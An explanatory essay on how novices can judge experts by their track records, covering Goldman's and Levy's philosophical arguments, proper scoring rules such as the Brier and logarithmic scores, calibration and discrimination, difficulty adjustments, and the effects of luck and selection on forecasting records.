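# Track records as evidence of expertise for people who cannot check the reasoning

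## Judging an expert whose reasoning you cannot follow

In epistemology, the novice/expert problem is how a novice, someone who cannot judge claims in a field from their own knowledge, can tell whom to believe about it. Most people are novices in most fields, and patients, jurors, investors and voters all act on claims they cannot verify. One remedy is to judge experts by their results instead of their reasoning. A person who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse occurred. A track record is a complete, dated list of one source's predictions and their outcomes. The hope is that a novice can use this list to judge an expert, as a colleague would by following the reasoning.

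Plato raises this problem in *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether someone who lacks medical knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Socrates thinks not, because examining a doctor means judging whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right, and only someone who knows medicine can judge either. Likewise, only someone who knows a craft can recognise others who know it. A little later, Socrates imagines a life in which no sham pilot, doctor or general escapes notice and true prophets have replaced the charlatans. To do so, he assumes, for the sake of argument, a general skill of detecting knowledge that he has just failed to find.

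More than two thousand years later, Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, reached a similar view of the modern layman. He believed, without having the evidence himself, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalled because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He argued that such beliefs can be rational, because having good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for a claim is itself a good reason to believe it. But the layman generally cannot confirm that the other person is an expert. Pointed questions may expose an obvious quack, but to judge a doctor's competence beyond that, a patient would have to know what doctors know. He can ask other doctors, but then he has to rely on them too. When experts disagree, Hardwig's layman must suspend belief or choose on an "admittedly nonrational basis". In a 1991 paper, Hardwig described trust in experts as "blind".

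In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) describes the novice/2-expert problem, in which two people who both claim expertise contradict each other and a novice must decide whom to believe without first becoming an expert. Scientists can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, but the novice has no answers to compare. Nor can the novice rely on the principle, held by some philosophers, that people may believe what others tell them unless they have reason not to. It favours both experts equally, and they cannot both be right. Goldman finds some encouragement in the courtroom, where a juror who never saw the crime can still find out whether each eyewitness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. He asks whether novices can make comparable checks on people whose claims rest on learning.

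Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge between two experts. The first is whether each expert answers objections to their arguments. The second is how many other experts take each side. The third is how third parties appraise the two, including through degrees and accreditations. The fourth is what each expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The fifth is how often each expert has been right before.

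Goldman thinks that this last kind may be the best, and the troubles of the other four explain why. Much of an expert's argument rests on premises that the novice cannot assess, and a well-coached speaker can look like a master of the subject. Counting heads is treacherous for a reason that a little probability makes exact. Let H be the disputed claim. One expert's belief in H supports it to the extent of the ratio

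P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

A second expert, Y, who agrees with X multiplies this ratio by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities are 1, the factor is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether H is true or false. A guru's agreement with a thousand such disciples is therefore no stronger evidence than the guru's opinion alone, and the novice may not know who is whose disciple. Credentials depend on the judgment of still more experts, and an unbiased person can be incompetent. Only past success connects the expert to facts the novice can see. Goldman hopes to base the other kinds of evidence on it, since experts verified this way can vouch for colleagues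 and train successors.

### How a novice can mark the answers

Goldman himself raises a problem with judging experts by their track records. To score an expert's past answers, a novice must know which were right, but a novice is by definition someone who does not know the answers in that field. If anyone can check some of the answers, it is unclear why those answers belong to the expert's field, or why getting them right should impress anyone.

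His solution is that a statement is "esoteric", or out of a novice's reach, only relative to a standpoint, and standpoints change with time. His example is a prediction that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but those in the streets of Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking up. The same statement will then be "exoteric", or open to anyone.

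Repairs work in the same way. When a car, an air-conditioning system or a living body breaks down, untrained people usually cannot name the right treatment, but they can watch someone apply it and see the thing work again. Goldman adds, only in passing, that the repaired system should recover faster than untreated systems do. This condition matters more for patients than for air conditioners, because many patients recover without treatment. A novice who sees one treated patient recover would still need to know how quickly untreated patients recover before crediting the doctor.

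Set out step by step, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. When the expert gave the past answers, the novice could only have guessed at them.
2. The novice can now check whether they were right.
3. The expert was right too often for luck to explain it.
4. So the expert has a special way of knowing, which the novice lacks.
5. The present question calls on that same way of knowing.

If all this is true, the novice has good reason to trust the expert's answer to the current question, or at least to prefer it to the answer of a rival with no such record.

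The opening premise excludes easy successes. Someone who predicts every year that July will be warmer than January in Santa Fe can have a perfect record without any expertise. Goldman argues against luck as the explanation by pointing out that many expert questions have a vast number of possible answers. A doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a craft on the moon had to find one workable series of steps among indefinitely many. This reply is fair for such cases but has much less force for yes-or-no questions, where guessers are right half the time. The novice then concludes that the expert has a special way of knowing. This is an inference to the best explanation, and it does not require the novice to understand what the expert does. Goldman supposes only that this way of knowing involves a body of information and a method for using it.

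He leaves the last premise largely implicit. He writes of verifying expertise in a "domain" by a record in that domain, and his definition of an expert already includes the ability to answer new questions there. A novice who grants that someone is an expert in this sense should therefore expect them to answer the next question in the domain correctly. But a way of knowing may cover much less than the whole domain. An astronomer who has correctly predicted twenty eclipses has shown a command of orbital motion. That record is almost no evidence that the astronomer can tell whether there is life on other planets, which is also a question for astronomers.

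### What counts as a usable record

A novice needs more than a few remembered successes to judge an expert by track record. A usable record meets five conditions. First, each prediction is dated before its outcome, since otherwise the novice cannot rule out hindsight. Second, each prediction is precise enough that people who otherwise disagree can agree on whether it came true. Third, the record includes every miss, because anyone can look good by choosing which predictions to show. Fourth, all the predictions come from one identifiable source, so the novice knows whom to consult again. Fifth, someone other than the forecaster decides which predictions came true. Meeting these conditions supports the claims that the expert knew the answers in advance, that the novice can check them, and that the successes were not luck. It does not show that the expert is reliable on the present question,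 because even a flawless record may consist of predictions that are not relevant to it.

A patient can judge a family doctor's track record moderately well. The prescription is dated, and the patient can usually tell without the doctor's help whether the ailment has gone. The doctor's predictions are sometimes vague, because "this should help" gives no date by which the patient should be better. The main obstacle is that the patient sees only his own case and perhaps those of a few friends. The doctor's failures are in other people's files, or those patients have moved to another practice. If a specialist and a pharmacist also contributed to the treatment, it is hard to tell who deserves credit for its success. If a hospital published every surgeon's results, with some adjustment for how ill the patients were, that record would be much closer to what a novice needs.

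Television pundits' predictions come with dates and names, but little else that would help an audience score them. A warning that the government is "in serious trouble" is compatible with anything the government does next. The audience hears about the correct predictions, generally from the pundit, who also judges the doubtful cases. People seem to follow such experts anyway. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, gives the example of investors who buy stocks on the advice of financial "gurus" whose market predictions are no better than chance. A large following is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked the expert's record.

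An expert witness's testimony has a date, a transcript and a single author, and it is often precise, but it tends to lack an outcome that bystanders can check. If an engineer testifies that a faulty valve caused an explosion, they may never be able to see for themselves whether it did. The verdict doesn't independently confirm the testimony, since the jury reaches it partly by believing the engineer. A professional witness therefore builds up a record of cases won. Goldman observes that a witness whom defendants regularly hire has an economic interest in sounding strong, because future work depends on it. Jurors also could not collect a witness's record themselves. American courts have instead relied on other experts. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony was whether its basis had won general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision kept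 general acceptance as one criterion alongside others such as peer review.

### How far the sceptics' objections reach

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are the right ones, but argues that novices cannot apply them where they are most needed, because applying them takes expertise. His title alludes to "epistemic trespassing", in which an expert in one field passes judgment on a dispute in another. Such judgments are unreliable, and Levy argues that a novice who judges whether experts are independent, unbiased or successful does the same thing with less training. In his view, people use these criteria only to extend trust they already have, for example from a university they respect to the people it employs, and those who reject climate science reason in the same way from a worse starting point.

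Applied to track records, the objection is strongest where the outcome is itself in dispute. Levy's example is the COVID lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths but probably also did harm through isolation and lost economic activity. Nobody can tell just by looking whether the benefits outweighed the harm. He adds that researchers still disagree about the 2008 recession. There are estimates of 10,000 or more extra suicides in Europe and North America and over 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, yet there is evidence that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If specialists cannot agree on how many people died, a novice cannot check a forecast of the number. The objection to using track records is sound in such cases, but it does not apply to eclipses, election results or air conditioners.

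In the handbook chapter *Experts*, Grundmann adopts Goldman's solution but thinks it applies only narrowly. He argues that many disciplines make no predictions and that outsiders cannot understand much of what laboratories confirm. He also points out that treating successful prediction as a sign of a true theory assumes scientific realism, which philosophers dispute. This last problem is less serious than it looks, because a novice who wants to know the date of the next eclipse does not need a true theory of gravity, as long as the predictions keep proving correct.

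Levy concedes that some records are plain to everyone, but argues that disputes with such records do not last: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". This is partly right, since the disputes that persist will mostly be those that no clear record has settled. But his argument applies only to records on the disputed question itself. A novice more often wants to use two people's records on settled questions to choose between their answers to an open one, and can still do so however long the dispute has lasted.

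Another objection is that the criteria only extend trust and never ground it. Even a public scoreboard requires trust in whoever keeps it, but that is a smaller demand than trust in an expert's theory, and a simulation suggests that deference to the right people can grow from very little. *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports a simulation built from the probabilities that 376 Americans had assigned to 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Each person became a simulated agent, and every agent began equally disposed to consult anyone. In each round an agent drew a claim and an informant at random, the truth was revealed, and the agent became more likely to consult whichever had come closer, the informant or itself. After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the correlation between how often others consulted an agent and the share of claims that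 agent had right was about 0.81. The agents kept no records and had no information about anyone's reasoning. Some agents also gained followers through lucky answers, which limited the gains. The result supports Goldman's view that trust can be earned from scratch, but the simulation assumes the two premises that Levy contests, namely that the truth always comes out at once and that the next claim always comes from the same pool as the last.

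The philosopher Johnny Brennan argues that novices who already hold a mistaken view most need criteria for choosing experts and are the most likely to misapply them, because they lack background knowledge and resist correction. He recommends that novices examine their own judgment as critically as they examine the experts. Even this may be too much to expect. In an exchange in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Brennan accepted that two critics were right to temper his "already reserved optimism" further. His objection probably applies less to track records than to credentials or arguments, because a complete list of precise predictions, scored by someone else, leaves little to interpret. But a partisan can still ignore the list or accuse the scorer of cheating, and Levy notes that climate contrarians do allege manipulation of the temperature record.

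The most far-reaching objection is that an expert's past successes may not be relevant to the present question. Levy describes a mechanic who fits new brake pads. The pads work, which is evidence that he can replace brake pads but not that the old ones needed replacing. Asking what friends' mechanics advise settles little, since friends drive differently; a proper test would assign drivers to mechanics at random. Even within one visit to a garage, doing the repair and judging whether it is needed may take different abilities, or honesty as well as ability. The same problem arises on a larger scale when critics accept an expert's successes but insist that the new case is unlike the old ones. To answer them, a novice would have to know what produced the successes, which, on Goldman's own account, novices don't know. This hardly matters when an astronomer predicts the next eclipse, but it matters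 a great deal when an epidemiologist with a fine record of forecasting case numbers is asked whether to close the schools.

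## Scoring a set of predictions

An expert's prediction of an eclipse is either right or wrong, but experts on weather, disease or elections more often give probabilities. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70% and the day stays dry, the forecast was neither right nor wrong. A novice can judge such forecasts only by comparing many of them with what happened. This comparison requires a scoring rule, which turns each probability and its outcome into a number. The choice of rule matters because under some rules people who know nothing score well, and under others forecasters can improve their scores by misstating what they believe.

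### Why counting correct calls fails

The simplest way to score a set of predictions is to count how many were right. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, did this in 1884 with his experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. According to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996), 2,708 of the 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes had occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases.

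Yet Finley did know something. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, whereas 100 random warnings would have matched about two tornadoes. Gilbert removed these lucky matches from the count and gave Finley 0.216 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he had wrongly forecast one (72 of 2,752), which gave 0.523. Both methods are reasonable, but Peirce's score is more than twice Gilbert's.

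When forecasts are probabilities, counting correct ones has a further fault. The scorer must first turn each probability into a yes or a no, usually by reading anything above 50% as a yes, so 51% and 99% are scored the same. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, imagine a forecaster who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't. This forecaster is scored as always correct, but anyone who acted on the probabilities would have treated each event as a toss-up. Counting also gives forecasters no reason to be honest about their doubts, since someone who believes 60% gets the same score by saying 99%.

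### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not play. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a forecaster often finds it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to analyse the weather. His remedy was to use squared errors. If p is the stated probability and y is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the Brier score is the average of

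(p − y)²

over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier himself added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so his figures are twice as large, and some writers still use his scale.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states p. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

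q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecast. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no statement has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one. Counting correct calls is proper but not strictly proper.

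This result depends on squaring the error. If the score were the plain gap between p and y, the expected score would be q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so the forecaster would do best by saying 0% or 100%. Someone who believes the chance is 70% would expect a gap of 0.42 if they said 70%, but only 0.30 if they said 100%.

The other common rule is the logarithmic score. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0 and all others are negative. This rule is also strictly proper, because the expected score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is highest when p equals q. The Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and their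 average stays at minus infinity however good their later forecasts are.

Take 20 events, half of which happen, and three forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Correct calls | Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on ten events (nine happen), 10% on the other ten (one happens) | 18 of 20 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| B | 50% on all twenty | 10 of 20 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| C | 100% where A says 90%, 0% where A says 10% | 18 of 20 | 0.10 | minus infinity |

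A's squared error is 0.01 on eighteen events and 0.81 on two, which averages 0.09. C's is 0 on eighteen events and 1 on two, which averages 0.10. C therefore ranks just behind A on the Brier score but last on the logarithmic score, infinitely far behind someone who always says 50%.

Neither verdict on C is simply correct. Anyone who had staked everything on C's certainties would have been ruined twice in twenty bets, and an infinite penalty fairly describes that. But in practice the penalty often depends on a convention. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) treats any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%. With those limits, C averages −0.692 and B −0.693, which is practically level. The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites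 an automated method of settling questions that got 1–5% of them wrong. At that error rate, a forecaster who was certain and right can receive an infinite penalty.

### Calibration and discrimination

A and C sort the events in exactly the same way, and C merely overstates the case. B does not overstate anything, but cannot tell one event from another. In 1973 Murphy, the later historian of the Finley affair, showed how to separate these two qualities within the Brier score. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out the formula and a short derivation. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. In group k, let P be the stated probability, f the share of events that happened, and w the group's share of all the forecasts. Let b be the base rate, the share of all the events that happened. Then the Brier score equals

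sum of w(P − f)² (calibration error)
− sum of w(f − b)² (discrimination)
+ b(1 − b) (base-rate uncertainty).

Calibration error is zero if 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, 20% of those given a 20% chance happen, and so on. Discrimination is high if events happen much more often in some groups than in others. Discrimination is subtracted because lower scores are better. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the events. It is largest, at 0.25, when half of them happen, and shrinks towards zero when nearly all or nearly none do.

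| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Siegert's derivation explains why the parts add up. Replacing each of C's forecasts with how often the event happened when C made that forecast turns 100% into 90% and 0% into 10%, which gives A's forecasts. This improves the score from 0.10 to 0.09, and the difference is C's calibration error. B, who states the base rate every time, scores 0.25, which is the base-rate uncertainty. The difference between 0.25 and the corrected score of 0.09 is the discrimination.

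For a novice, C's overconfidence is a less serious fault than B's unvarying forecasts, because someone who has C's record can correct for it by hearing "certain" as "90%". Nobody can correct B's forecasts this way, because they are the same whatever is about to happen. B could be perfectly calibrated just by knowing how often such events occur, without knowing anything about a particular one. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives a matching test of usefulness: a forecaster's discrimination must exceed their calibration error, since otherwise a person could do at least as well by stating the base rate.

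Calibration alone can favour the worse forecaster. Paleka and colleagues describe a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and a separate question about each one's chances. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five favourites wins, which is 20% rather than the predicted 10%, so this forecaster is less well calibrated but far more helpful to anyone who wants to know who the next pope will be. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, at about 0.0085 for the informed forecaster and 0.0099 for the other, though the gap looks tiny because the answer to nearly every question is no.

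Brier wrote that good agreement between stated and observed probabilities was not enough to show that forecasts were useful, and that the most useful ones were generally those near 0% or 100%. In a series of 85 rain forecasts he reported, rain fell on only half of the occasions given a probability of 80% or more. It fell much less often when the stated probability was low, so the forecasts did distinguish wet periods from dry ones, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the probability scale.

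The decomposition needs enough forecasts in each group. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, each group holds one event, so its frequency is 0% or 100% and discrimination comes out perfect regardless of skill. Scorers avoid this by pooling nearby probabilities, such as those from 60% to 70%, but then the calibration figure depends partly on where they set the boundaries between groups.

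### Comparing records on different questions

Base-rate uncertainty does not depend on the forecaster, but it can outweigh everything else in the score. Suppose someone says 2% about each of many events, and 2% of them happen. The Brier score is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, less than a quarter of A's 0.09. A novice who compared the two scores would prefer this forecaster, who has shown no discrimination, to A, who has shown a great deal.

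The same thing happens within a mixed set of questions. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 events with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts all the rare events perfectly but says 50% for the others, and scores about 0.125. A second has no insight into the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the others, for an overall score of about 0.10. The second gets the better score, although many people would pay more for the first.

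Data on real forecasts suggest that the questions have a large effect on scores. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, put 40 questions from each of three sources to seven language models. Differences between questions accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in Brier scores, and differences between models for at most 7.5%. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and they probably resemble one another more than a real expert resembles a charlatan. Still, a forecaster's average score on one list of questions is a poor guide to how they would compare with someone who answered a different list. Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparison only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations.

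One remedy is to score each forecaster against a baseline. The usual formula is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score),

where the baseline is someone who always states the base rate. A's skill is 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 0.64, and C's is 0.60. B and the person who always says 2% both get 0, as they should. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores of this kind are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, although for the Brier score the gain from dishonest answers becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate.

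The result also depends on how demanding the baseline is, and the right baseline for a novice is whatever they could predict without the expert. Siegert tested forecasts of Europe's average summer temperature, made each spring from 1983 to 2009, using an error score for forecasts that give a range of outcomes. The forecasts scored 0.138 degrees, more than a third lower than the 0.22 scored by a baseline drawn from all the summers in the period. But summers were getting warmer, and a simple formula using the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18. The forecasts' error was less than a quarter lower than that.

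Even a good base rate does not measure how hard the predictions are. If someone picks ten dates with a solar eclipse and ten without, the base rate is 50% and the baseline score is 0.25, but anyone with an almanac would score 0, which counts as perfect skill.

Comparing rivals on shared questions avoids this, because an easy question is easy for both. Forecasting tournaments often make a similar comparison between each forecaster and a whole crowd. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) takes each forecast's Brier score and subtracts the score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people. Because those forecasts are recent, this also removes some of the advantage of answering late, when more news is out. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) covers 398 questions and rescales the scores on each one to the same average and spread before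 combining them. The forecasting site Metaculus has a "peer score", which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives as 100 times the difference between the logarithm of a forecaster's probability and the logarithm of the geometric mean of everyone else's. All of these scores depend on how good the other forecasters are, so a middling forecaster among specialists may be better than the winner of an amateur contest.

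When two forecasters share no questions, a scorer can try to estimate how hard each question was. ForecastBench, a running test of language models' forecasts, does this. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, ordinary Brier scores served well enough while everyone answered the same questions, but not once newer models faced newer ones. The adjusted score is

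adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For a question taken from a prediction market, the difficulty is the market's own Brier score. For other questions, a statistical model estimates the forecasters' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Suppose X scores 0.20 on one set and Y scores 0.10 on another, so Y looks better. If a third forecaster, Z, answered both sets and scored 0.25 on X's questions and 0.08 on Y's, then X did better than Z and Y did worse. *An IRT forecasting model* takes a related approach from exam marking, where candidates may have sat different papers.

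This reasoning assumes that a question that is hard for Z is about equally hard for X and Y. If Z is weak on the subject of X's questions, X will look better than they are. X and Y may also be linked only through a long chain of other forecasters. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that one leading language model had no questions in common with the superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, so the two could be compared only through other models. Good Judgment makes the same criticism in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The company has a commercial interest in superforecasters' reputation, but the criticism is correct.

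These adjustments matter most for able people who take on hard problems. Huang, in *Track Records*, notes that a top scientist may care only about extremely difficult questions and so have a worse record than less able colleagues. Suppose this scientist scores 0.20 on questions where other specialists average 0.24, while a colleague scores 0.06 on routine questions where the average is 0.05. The colleague has the better raw score, but the scientist does better after adjustment. The adjustment works only if other people have tried the hard questions. If nobody else has, there is no way to tell from the scores whether 0.20 is good or bad. Judging a forecaster who deliberately picks easy questions requires the same comparison.

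### What a single score hides

Two forecasters can get the same Brier score on the same questions and still be very different. Suppose a fourth forecaster, D, gives 70% to each of the ten events that happen and 30% to each of the ten that don't. Every gap is 0.3, so D's Brier score is 0.09, the same as A's. But D made no large errors, while A made two. D's calibration error is 0.09 and discrimination is 0.25, the highest possible on these events. A listener who had learned to take D's 70% as a yes would have been right every time.

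Kučinskas and colleagues use a forecaster like D to explain their Brier Index, which is 100% × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). Both A and D score 70%. The index is easier to read than a squared error and ranks forecasters in the same order, from which Kučinskas and colleagues conclude that it is strictly proper. A commenter on their post rightly questions this, because on a single question the index is 100% minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and forecasters do best on that measure by exaggerating. The index is therefore a sensible way to display a ranking but a bad way to decide what to pay someone for a single forecast.

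An average Brier score is also barely affected by mistakes about small risks. If the true risk is 2% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected penalty is (0.02 − 0.001)², or about 0.0004. The penalty is the same for saying 50% when the true probability is 51.9%. Under the logarithmic score, the first mistake is penalized more than fifty times as heavily as the second. Gneiting and Raftery explain such differences by the decisions that people make with forecasts. Someone might carry an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 40%, while a mayor might evacuate a town if the chance of a flood is above 1%. A proper score for yes/no events is a weighted sum over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, whereas the logarithmic score gives the 1% threshold about 25 times the weight of the 50% threshold. The logarithmic score is therefore more relevant to the mayor than the Brier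 score, and the forecaster's predictions before past floods are more relevant than either.

Proper scores can also rank the same forecasters differently, because real forecasters make different kinds of mistakes. An honest forecaster with perfect information would do best under all of them. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one language model, each with a different proper score as its reward, and tested them on 965 questions. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648. The copy trained on the logarithmic score had a Brier score of 0.1653, but it had the best logarithmic score and the smallest calibration error. The gap in Brier scores is too small to matter to a user, and the main comparison used only one training run per score.

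Yes/no questions leave out how far a forecast was from the truth. If the question is whether inflation will exceed 3%, then 3.1% and 12% count as the same outcome. A forecaster can instead give a probability for every range of values, and the continuous ranked probability score measures the whole forecast. The scorer works out the Brier score for whether the outcome was at or below each possible threshold, then adds up the scores across all thresholds. The total is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. If the forecaster named a single figure, the total is the distance between that figure and the outcome.

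In Huang's example of what this adds, a coin lands heads 40% of the time. Johnny and Mina each assign a 70% probability to that figure, but Johnny puts his remaining 30% on a figure of 90% and Mina puts hers on 50%. Their Brier scores are equal, although Mina was much closer. Under the continuous score, Johnny's penalty is 0.045 and Mina's is 0.009. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) extends Murphy's three parts to forecasts of this kind. The two types of question can also produce different rankings, as *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) found with language models.

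### What to ask for besides the score

A novice cannot tell whether a forecaster's Brier score of 0.165 is good without something to compare it with. The best model in Turtel and colleagues' test scored roughly that. 28.5% of the events happened, so someone who always predicted 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The model's error was about 19% lower than that, compared with about 9% lower before training. The first things to ask for are therefore the base rate, the score of the best simple alternative and, if possible, the score of a rival who answered the same questions.

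A novice should next ask for a calibration table that shows, for each level of stated probability, how many forecasts the person made and how many of the events happened. The table needs counts because "90% came true" could mean nine events or nine hundred. A novice with a calculator can use it to work out both the calibration error and the discrimination. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. A novice should also ask what limit the scorer placed on extreme probabilities. If the score is a total rather than an average, it also depends on how many questions the forecaster answered. Metaculus, for example, adds up its "baseline" scores for one of its leaderboards, so a forecaster can climb it by answering more questions as well as by answering them better.

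Finally, the novice should ask to see the forecaster's worst misses and the list of questions. The misses show whether a respectable average includes a few confident predictions that were badly wrong, as C's does. The list shows what subjects the score covers and whether the questions were hard or routine.

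## Luck, cherry-picking and selected records

An adviser can have a good record without skill, even if the record is carefully scored. An adviser who guesses may be lucky. One who makes many predictions may show only those that came true. And when enough people guess, a few will do very well, and those are the ones the public hears about. All three possibilities undermine the claim that the expert was right too often for luck to explain it, but a check that exposes one may miss the others.

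### Luck in an honest record

Suppose that one adviser in 1,000 gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, while the other 999 guess and get half right. A novice picks an adviser at random, and the adviser's next ten calls are all correct. A guesser manages this only once in 1,024 attempts, so the novice may feel almost certain of having found a skilled adviser. But skilled advisers are about as rare as such streaks. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the adviser is skilled are now

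odds beforehand × P(ten right | skilled) / P(ten right | guessing)
= 1/999 × 0.8¹⁰ / 0.5¹⁰
≈ 1/999 × 110
≈ 0.11,

which is a probability of about 10%. A head count gives the same answer. Among 10,000 advisers, ten are skilled, and about one of those ten will get every call right. So will about ten of the 9,990 guessers. The novice should expect the adviser's eleventh call to be right only 53% of the time.

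The answer depends heavily on how common skill was to begin with, and on the length of the record.

| Record | How many times likelier from a skilled adviser than from a guesser | Chance of skill if 1 adviser in 1,000 is skilled | Chance of skill if 1 in 10 is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 right out of 10 | 27 | 3% | 75% |
| 10 out of 10 | 110 | 10% | 92% |
| 16 out of 20 | 47 | 5% | 84% |
| 40 out of 50 | about 15,000 | 94% | 99.9% |

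A record of 40 correct predictions out of 50 is far better evidence of expertise than a record of ten out of ten, despite its ten mistakes. A novice who insists on a perfect record will tend to choose people who have made few predictions.

In some fields nobody can build up a long record. *When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024) mentions Allan Lichtman, an American professor known for correctly predicting nine of ten presidential elections, who then forecast that Kamala Harris would win in 2024. Someone tossing a coin would get at least nine out of ten about 1% of the time, so his record was some evidence of skill. But presidential elections come every four years, so a record of fifty forecasts would take two centuries to build.

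When two rivals have answered the same questions, the novice can work out how many questions it takes to tell them apart. Suppose one forecaster's average Brier score is better by 0.02. On a single question the gap may go either way, and suppose its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 0.2. Over n questions, the standard deviation of the average gap is 0.2/√n. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times that figure, because two equally good forecasters would differ by so much in only 5% of comparisons. This requires

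n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 385 questions.

Even 385 questions are too few to detect the difference reliably. If the better forecaster's true advantage is 0.02, the observed gap will fall below 0.02 by chance about half the time, and a contest of that length will then fail to show the difference. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 785 questions. If the advantage is half as large, both question counts quadruple.

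The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. Zweig (2015), in *Can You See the Future?*, notes that 98% of economists expected interest rates to rise in 2014, but rates fell. A forecaster who had guessed that rates would fall might have answered a dozen questions about bonds, mortgages and bank shares correctly because of that one guess.

A record of 30 independent tries can also mislead. In *Financial Flimflam*, Shermer (2011) describes how the television presenter John Stossel threw 30 darts at a page of stocks on his programme. The stocks he hit had gained 31% that year, against 9.5% for the picks of the ten largest managed funds. Stossel admitted that he had been lucky, and said that with enough darts to cover the whole market, the gain would have been 12%.

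### Whether success lasts

If a record reflects skill, the people who did best in one period should also do well in the next, while lucky guessers should fall back to the average. A novice can check this without understanding the subject.

Luck cannot explain most of the consistency in some forecasters' results. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of the superforecasters in Tetlock's tournament, the top 2% of entrants, kept that rank the following year. If the rankings had been pure luck, about 2% would have done so. The correlation between forecasters' results in one year and the next was about 0.65. Part of this consistency may be due to the organisers, who teamed the superforecasters with one another after their first success.

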